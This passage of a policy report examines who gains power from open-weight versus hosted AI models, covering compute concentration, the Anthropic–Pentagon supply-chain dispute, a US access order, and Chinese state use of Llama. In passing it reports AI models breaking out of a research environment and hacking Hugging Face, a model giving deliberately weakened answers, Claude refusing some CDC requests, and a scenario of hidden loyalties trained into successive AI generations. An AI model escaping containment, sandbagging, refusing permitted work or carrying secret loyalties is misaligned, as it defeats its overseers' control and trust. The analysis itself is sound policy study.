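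That last proposal would give the journalist AI comparable to a prosecutor's, which an open model cannot guarantee because her laptop will not match the computing power of a prosecutor's data centre. But she would have it only while the government obeyed the law. Mowshowitz doubts that democratic limits will hold by default once a state no longer needs many willing people to fight for it and carry out its orders. A government may also punish a provider that tries to set limits, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

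Mandatory testing could also let a government block models that are politically inconvenient rather than dangerous. Amodei would allow it to block models only over the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A government could evade these limits more easily with a closed model, because it can stop the model with one order to the provider. The June export-control order kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, although Anthropic disputed how serious the underlying security flaw was.

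### Commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a financial reason to worry about open ones. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models limit what the closed laboratories can charge even without winning much of the market. Nvidia accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" in a statement to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

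Amodei replies that he opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which would have protected American AI companies from competition. In a post on X in August, he added that the rules Anthropic supports are stricter for the leading companies than for their challengers. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Amodei's opposition to the ban is some evidence that he is sincere, but his other proposals would help Anthropic. Action against distillation would make it harder for competitors to copy what its models can do, and chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. The charge of self-interest is therefore a reason to check both companies' factual claims, such as how far China can get without American chips, against evidence that neither supplied.

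## The case that computers and institutions matter more than weights

Some people doubt that publishing a model's weights does much to settle who has power, though supporters and opponents of open release both treat it as the deciding factor. Critics of the big technology companies argue that a model is of little use without computers, data and a way to reach users, most of which those companies already control. Researchers who study how AI might help someone seize a state argue that a country can keep power spread out without publishing its most dangerous models, so long as nobody has sole use of them.

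### What a model needs besides weights

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West set out the critics' case in *Nature* in 2024. They grant that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. But making and running a large one also takes chips, data, software tools and a lot of human labour, and a few companies dominate the supply of most of these. They think the word "open" hides that dependence. Whittaker was running the encrypted messaging service Signal when the paper appeared, so she took state surveillance seriously.

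Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) cite that paper in *If open source is to win, it must go public* when they warn that volunteers who think they are building shared infrastructure may be feeding "a pipeline that concentrates power". Their own argument is that most people can run an ordinary program on the computer they already have, but a large model needs costly graphics chips, engineers to keep it running, and usually more training before it is good at a particular job. Without these, they write, open weights are "inert". They compare this to a free library so vast that visitors cannot find a book without hiring a private guide.

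The word "inert" fits Kimi K3, which the journalist could download but has no computer powerful enough to run. It is too strong for the small models that run on her laptop.

Tan and colleagues also write that all the strongest and most-used open models began with well-funded private companies. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about six million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000 and the fully open OLMo 2-7B had 29,000.

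### Who makes the models people download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured how far a few developers dominate open models. They used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses, so for many of their figures they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

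One of their measures was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how close a market is to monopoly. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one developer had every download, H would be 1. If ten developers had a tenth each, it would be 0.1.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Concentration then fell steeply as hobbyists took up the image generator Stable Diffusion and published thousands of variations on it. The share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half, even when Longpre and colleagues credited each adapted model to the original's developer. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time among Chinese companies. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones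 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had 14 per cent. More than half of these downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international online groups.

These numbers count against the view that a few American firms own open AI, but they do less to weaken the argument about compute. The most downloaded developer in that last year, with 16.4 per cent of downloads, was an account called lmstudio-community, which mainly repackages other people's models so that they run well on ordinary computers. This helps people with laptops, but repackaging would not produce a new model if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

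The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median only from 326 million to 406 million, because a few users were running enormous models while most ran tiny ones. K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many parameters as the 2025 median model. Among the most popular models, only about a fifth of 2025 downloads were of models that generate text, so the figures describe image tools and text classifiers at least as much as chatbots.

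A student's download and an interior ministry's also count equally in the records. The records are good evidence that many people take part in open AI, but weak evidence about who gains power from it, because they don't show what computers each downloader had to run the model on. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, which has an interest in open AI appearing to flourish, though the team released its data for others to check.

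### Amodei's claim and the replies

The compute argument reached a wider audience in August 2026 through a dispute over a remark attributed to Dario Amodei. On the *All-In* podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said several people had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this nonsense.

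Baker then wrote a long post, which *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) gives in Chinese. Baker argued that if AI is dangerous, society can either use regulation to concentrate it in a few chosen companies and politicians, or distribute it widely. He preferred to distribute it, with as many AI systems as possible, so that at least one would be likely to share his values. He also expected the systems to keep one another in check.

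Amodei called this a false choice. He wrote that AI "structurally" concentrates power because of the scaling laws, not regulation. He thought open weights "do help some" but are nowhere near sufficient, since they "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He identified this group as roughly the frontier laboratories, plus perhaps the hardware providers.

Baker replied about twenty minutes later, thanking Amodei but saying that he still found Amodei's public messages too weighted towards risk. He did not address the point about compute, and his earlier post doesn't answer it either. A thousand systems with different values can check one another only if they have roughly comparable resources, and Baker gave no reason to expect that they would.

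Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also supported open models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, he compared AI to the printing press and the internet, and argued that a society needs AI systems with diverse values for the same reason it needs diverse media. This is a better answer to Amodei on censorship than on hacking. A reader who wants to know what happened at Tiananmen can ask five modest models from five countries and compare the answers. It doesn't matter much to her that somebody else owns a bigger computer, unless they are using it to break into her phone.

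The compute argument is strongest where people compete directly, as in hacking, surveillance or a struggle for control of the state. Amodei did not measure how much power shifts, and "somewhat" covers a wide range. His list of compute owners also leaves out governments, which own some data centres and can give orders to the companies that own the rest. Giving those orders is easier when there are few companies. Decentralised training is one proposed way to avoid this control.

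Amodei proposed institutions as the alternative. He compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but defend vulnerable people much better than a mob does. At their best, he wrote, institutions vest power in ideas rather than people. In an earlier exchange that 瓦砾村夫 reproduces, Eran Shir, who founded the technology company Nexar, said he would take the case for concentrated AI more seriously if Amodei gave a public committee of experts and representatives the power to decide what happens to Anthropic's models. Shir doubted that Amodei would do this.

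### How AI could remove the need for helpers

Courts have no soldiers, so they can restrain a president only if officials and officers obey the court rather than the president. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what happens when those people are no longer needed. The report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It identifies three ways such AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy.

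One danger, which Buterin also fears, is that an AI workforce loyal to a single leader could replace the people who might refuse his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots that have learned to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Nobody has to be plotting anything at that stage, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and a demand that the robots obey him sounds reasonable.

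AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do his company's research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until the company's technology reached the army. In April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect, and building it in took enough technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The concern is that a company that has automated its research would no longer have those colleagues.

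The remaining danger is exclusive access. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading developers. Within each one, executives or officials might demand unrestricted use of a model while staff and the public wait for a weaker version. Those executives or officials could then plan and hack better than everyone else. They might not need much force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

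Publishing weights does not prevent openly loyal machines, because an army can train either an open or a closed model to obey one man. It helps a little against secret loyalties, because outsiders can examine the model. But Forethought wants auditors to see the training data too, and ideally the code, and Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Openness helps most against exclusive access, provided the published model is close to the best one. Even then, Forethought warns, in a point close to Amodei's, that a few people will still have exclusive capabilities if only they have the compute to get the model's best performance.

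### No one, one, several or everyone

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare who might hold a capability that is itself dangerous. If everyone has it, no small group gains an advantage over the rest, but terrorists and hostile states have it too. Withholding it from everyone avoids both dangers unless somebody, most likely a senior insider, gets round the guardrails and becomes the only person with the capability. They strongly advise against leaving it with one actor. They prefer to give it to several trusted ones, such as auditors, government AI safety institutes and members of both the executive and the legislature, with more than one of them monitoring its use.

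This works only if the holders are independent. Five agencies amount to one actor if a president can dismiss all five heads.

Forethought's advice varies with the capability. It wants strategic abilities such as planning, forecasting, political persuasion and legal analysis to be public wherever possible. If only one party had a superhuman campaign manager, it could win every election, but Forethought sees little risk of catastrophe if all parties have one. Where full publication would do harm, Forethought would still give outsiders the same access as the head of state. These outsiders could include opposition politicians, foreign officials, civil society groups and journalists.

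The report recommends against sharing military capabilities widely. Both the executive and the legislature should oversee weapons research, and no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could prevent this by giving each junior officer control of a small group of machines, so that a general still needs their cooperation. It could also require several officials to approve an order, perhaps with a judge able to veto it. The army should buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, since otherwise a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI could reach every weapon. The report does recommend giving employees and auditors access to AI research capabilities, so that nobody can build in a loyalty that others lack the skill to find.

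Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the armed forces. Several parties should monitor even this defensive use, because someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of repairing it. Once the most important systems are safe, more people should get access.

All this is easier to apply to a hosted service than to downloadable weights. A general-purpose model may be good at both strategy and hacking, and whoever downloads it gets both abilities. A hosted provider can answer questions about election law and refuse to write a cyberattack, but an open-weight developer would have to keep the hacking ability out during training or withhold the whole model. Sharing strategy widely while restricting cyberattacks may therefore leave a provider between the opposition and the model, able to log the opposition's questions about strategy.

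### A hacking model for selected defenders

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic did something close to what the report advises on cybersecurity. Its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and the company judged it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access for defensive work to chosen partners, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

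The journalist may gain more from this than she would from having the model. If Apple finds a flaw in the iPhone and repairs it, her phone downloads the repair, and any spy agency that was using the flaw can no longer get in that way. She needs no chips or expertise. If Anthropic had published the weights straight away, the agency could have used the model to look for flaws too, and Apple would have had no head start on repairing them.

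The scheme is a weak way of spreading power, though. One company decided which infrastructure mattered and whom to trust, with no agreed public criteria. A government could press Anthropic or one of its partners for details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic also had the model before any of the defenders did.

antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, thinks the first serious AI accident is very likely to happen inside a leading laboratory, or among the few outsiders with access. An incident in July 2026 supports the part about laboratories. OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Baker says that the only remedy turned out to be an open-source model. If he is right, a company under attack got its help from published weights and not from any privileged circle of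 defenders.

Whether such a group is a safeguard probably depends on how long its exclusive access lasts. Anthropic expected that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, but open models are only months behind in hacking. The defenders therefore have too little time to finish the work, though they also hold their privileged access only briefly. If a government banned strong open models, the defenders would have more time, but a handful of companies and the officials who supervise them could keep the best hacking tools to themselves indefinitely. Forethought's advice to widen access after the urgent repairs matters most in that case, but nobody can enforce it under a voluntary scheme.

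### Publicly owned AI

If power depends on who controls the computers, the public could respond by owning some of them. Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. They want people outside the big companies to be able to use and change competitive models, and they would put universities, national laboratories, public utilities and non-profits in charge. Two of the four authors belong to the Public AI Network, which campaigns for this.

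Governments already pursue versions of public AI. India pays private laboratories for models and computing. In New York State, academic and civic groups develop systems together through the Empire AI project. Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. Tan and colleagues also count China's close control over its private AI companies as an existing approach, so calling AI "public" gives little assurance to someone who fears the government.

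Public ownership protects users better against a foreign state than against their own. After Washington cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, Britain began to assess how losing the leading American models would affect it. Kahn notes that the government presents a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan and a £500 million fund as its answer to that dependence. The spending may leave less for an American official to switch off. But a British reporter who moves her work to a state-owned service would then have the British state as her provider.

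Tan and colleagues address the objection that public AI would be slow and open to capture. They reply that public bodies produced GPS and the internet, and that institutions such as the physics laboratory CERN show how to resist capture. They think the greater risk is having no real alternative to private power. They admit that Meta would profit if taxpayers paid to run its open models. Their reply deals mainly with waste and special interests, and less with a government that wants to read what citizens type.

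Forethought opposes putting all frontier development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers. A single project would have no rival able to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the army and the civil service would both depend on it. Public AI spread over many institutions avoids these problems better than a national champion does. Tan and colleagues favour one such design, "Airbus for AI", in which many national bodies would cooperate as public utilities. A Norwegian reporter investigating her own government could then work on a document using a machine in another member country. Norwegian police would need that country's help to get the document, though authorities there could still ask for it.

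## Whether companies that host AI models can refuse a government

A government can deal with an AI company as a customer that wants the model for its own work, or as an authority that can order the company to change how it treats everyone else. People who want the best models kept closed argue that a provider can refuse, mostly thinking of the government as a customer, while people who want open models mostly think of it as an authority and argue that a provider gives the state a single company to pressure. Anthropic dealt with the American government in both roles in 2026. It refused the Pentagon's terms in February, which did it considerable harm, but in June it obeyed a Commerce Department order the day it arrived, although it thought the order was wrong.

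### The Pentagon's demand

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the history of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

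That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon thought these unnecessary because the law and military policy already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives Americans little protection, because much of the surveillance they would object to may be legal.

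On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut out a supplier whose products might be sabotaged. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

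Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to impose that wider boycott.

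### The "operational veto"

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the justification in a four-page memo on 2 March, after the announcement. He argued that by insisting on its terms Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". If the company disapproved of a military operation, he argued, it might disable Claude or change its behaviour while troops depended on it. The Pentagon might not notice the change in advance, because nobody can fully inspect how a model works.

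Michael later gave two reasons for thinking that Anthropic wanted such a role. He said its leaders had told a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

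Anthropic's main answer was that it has no technical means to see what officials ask a Claude model, alter the model or shut it down once it has delivered the model to the Pentagon's systems. It also cannot update the model like ordinary software, but has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

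That remaining fear has some basis, since Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers. But Lin found no articulable reason to believe that the company would sabotage a model it sold to the military. A supplier of almost any complex software could hide something in an update.

Anthropic's technical answer also shows that it could do little to enforce its two limits. Unlike a customer of a hosted service, the Pentagon ran Claude where Anthropic could not see how it was used. If officials had used it to sort through Americans' messages, they would have broken the contract, but Anthropic would probably not have found out. Claude's training might have led it to refuse, and Anthropic could have withheld the next version. Otherwise, the Pentagon was in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model.

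### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to use two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes, section 4713, to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. After Anthropic won in California, the government argued that the win did not undermine the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

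| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
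| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. That law targets covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly argued about a contract.

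The timing persuaded her that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Hegseth also gave no real explanation of why milder measures would not work, although the statute required one.

The appeals court was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it in early June.

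Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), pointed out that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such episode, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited the dispute over the military operation, which he thought had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

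The wording of section 4713 made the government's case easier because it did not require the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as an enemy. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas concluded the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. On this reading, a safeguard that a company announces openly can count as a supply chain risk if the customer objects to it.

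The two courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. He found the process fair as well, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and let it respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Neither ruling gives a company the right to keep both its restrictions and its government contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she based her free-speech ruling on Anthropic's public statements. The civil-liberties group FIRE (2026) and its allies had urged her to treat Claude's safeguards themselves as protected speech. If courts accepted that argument, a government would find it harder to punish a company for building a model that refuses to help with surveillance.

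On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had still not ruled on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

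The exclusion that remains in force is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. In the California case, government lawyers accepted that the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for their other customers, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Anthropic could afford to go to court in two cities, but a small provider facing the same threat might have accepted the government's terms.

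### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department did not ask Anthropic to do any work for it.

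The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, and its other models stayed available throughout.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic examined a demonstration, it found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

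This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger. The government may have known more than it disclosed. But users had no way to judge whether the order was reasonable, and Anthropic was largely guessing at the government's reason. The company obeyed the order but objected that it had not followed the kind of transparent legal process Anthropic wants for blocking unsafe models.

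A Norwegian journalist halfway through a project with Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that evening, because a US government department had sent one company a letter that covered her along with other foreigners. Nobody had to suspect her of anything, read her documents or ask a Norwegian court.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights before June, a hosting company in Norway could have kept offering the model, and the journalist could have moved her work there. But American hosts might also have received letters, and she would have gained nothing if the government had acted before publication, when it only had to stop one company.

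Published weights would have been a drawback if the danger had been real, because they cannot be recalled. If the jailbreak had let anyone break into hospital computers, for instance, withdrawing the hosted model for three weeks would have given Anthropic time to strengthen its safeguards.

The Pentagon already had some of the independence that the journalist lacked, because it could keep using the Claude models on its own systems until it chose to remove them.

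An order to block only foreign users would be less drastic, but it could intrude further on privacy because the company would need to know every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would let Americans keep their access under another order like June's, but they would also give providers a record of who each user is. Anthropic already kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and courts can demand stored chat logs.

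### Licensing without a licensing law

The government has also gained influence over models before their release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days early. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concluded that this amounted to a licensing system, although Congress had not created one. A company can refuse to join a voluntary framework, but after June it has good reason to worry about what might happen if it refuses.

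A public licensing law could also be abused, but it would normally set out the standard companies had to meet and how they could appeal. Informal requests leave much less for a court or journalist to examine. If an official asked a company to delay a model because its answers to political questions were inconvenient, and the company quietly agreed, the public might never find out. The 2026 examples concern security and do not show that any official has done this.

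Governments can also put this kind of pressure on open-weight developers. An American company that plans to publish a model has offices, staff and contracts that the government can threaten. Pressure works best before publication, and a developer that expects it may decide not to publish.

### Refusals by Microsoft and OpenAI

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's investigators had relied on business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and had not read the ministry's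 data.

Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look. A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' files, whether the customer is a newspaper or an intelligence agency, has trouble noticing when one of them stores a surveillance archive. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's decision may have delayed the unit and deprived it of some useful software, but it did not destroy the recordings.

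OpenAI can see more because it monitors how people use ChatGPT. In February 2025 it reported that it had banned users who wanted help with code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI reported more bans, including one on a user who had asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk".

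These bans show that a host can catch people working for state surveillance and tell the public what they were trying to build. But such people can easily carry on after a ban. The monitoring tool described in February appeared to run at least partly on one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI could stop helping the tool's makers with their code, but neither OpenAI nor Meta could switch off the makers' copy of Llama.

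OpenAI's published cases cannot show how often providers miss such work, or how they treat governments they do business with. A provider has less to lose by banning a few accounts linked to a foreign rival than by refusing a department of its own government. Anthropic's dispute is better evidence of what a provider will do when it has a lot to lose by refusing, though it is only one case.

### When a rival will accept the work

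Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff in a memo that the safety measures reported in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but the memo is not enough to establish what those measures can do.

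Refusals are hard to sustain when several suppliers can do the job, because all of them must refuse. If each of n capable suppliers would independently refuse with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. When each is 90 per cent likely to refuse, that chance is about 59 per cent with five suppliers and about 35 per cent with ten. If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the chance falls to zero, because the government can download it without asking. The Pentagon made agreements with suppliers of open models in May 2026.

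Companies influence one another's decisions. If one refuses publicly, others may find it easier to do the same. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Punishing the first company to refuse has the opposite effect. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. This gives suppliers a reason not to ask for limits on surveillance.

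Refusal still has some practical effect. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude because its systems and contractors depended on it. A company also has more bargaining power if the government would lose access to the best model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening Anthropic, and by April officials were discussing with the company how to use Mythos. The company keeps that bargaining power only while it stays ahead of its rivals.

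The dispute also made public what the Pentagon wanted permission to do. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", few people outside the government would have known that the company had once prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, or that officials had insisted it drop the prohibition. Voters and legislators could act on that information even though the Pentagon found other suppliers.

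Unlike a single provider's refusal, an act of Congress against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind the Pentagon whether it used Claude, a competitor's model or weights it had downloaded. Someone outside the Pentagon would still need the power to inspect its systems, since even Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude.

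## How governments themselves use open-weight models

When a provider refuses to help with surveillance, a government can turn to a model it has downloaded. Opponents of open release expect this to give governments means of repression they would otherwise lack. A documented case supports them only if the government could not have done the same work with its own model, a company's hosted model, or older software. If it could have, the published weights may have saved it time or money without giving it a new power.

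The best-documented cases are Chinese. Chinese agencies publish tenders and announcements that foreign researchers can search, and OpenAI has described what it saw Chinese users doing on ChatGPT. A ministry in any country can download an open-weight model without telling anyone, so the lack of known cases elsewhere is weak evidence that other governments don't use them.

### Llama in Chinese military and police research

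In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 13B to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Reuters). They did not say whether it had entered service. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta executive called "a drop in the ocean". Two researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", or processing large amounts of data to support police decisions.

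Meta's licence prohibited military use and espionage, and the company called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the licence. If Meta had kept Llama closed, it could have refused these researchers access.

They would probably have found a substitute for Llama. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that 89 Chinese judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlyTek, by October 2024. A domestic model might have been weaker than Llama or cost more, but the experiments in the papers did not obviously need the best model.

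### A tool for watching protests abroad

The monitoring tool whose makers OpenAI banned in February 2025 was aimed more directly at individuals. In their sales material, the makers called it the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". It was supposed to search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The makers claimed their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

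OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the tool's code most often named Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not verify the sales claims or tell whether anyone had deployed the tool.

A model with eight billion parameters can run on a good laptop, and many other models can pick out posts about a protest. The same account was working on code that referred to Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model, so its user already knew of alternatives. Keyword searches could have done part of the job, but they would have missed posts that described a protest in unexpected words. Forcing the makers to switch from Llama to Qwen would not have made a Uyghur exile in Berlin any safer.

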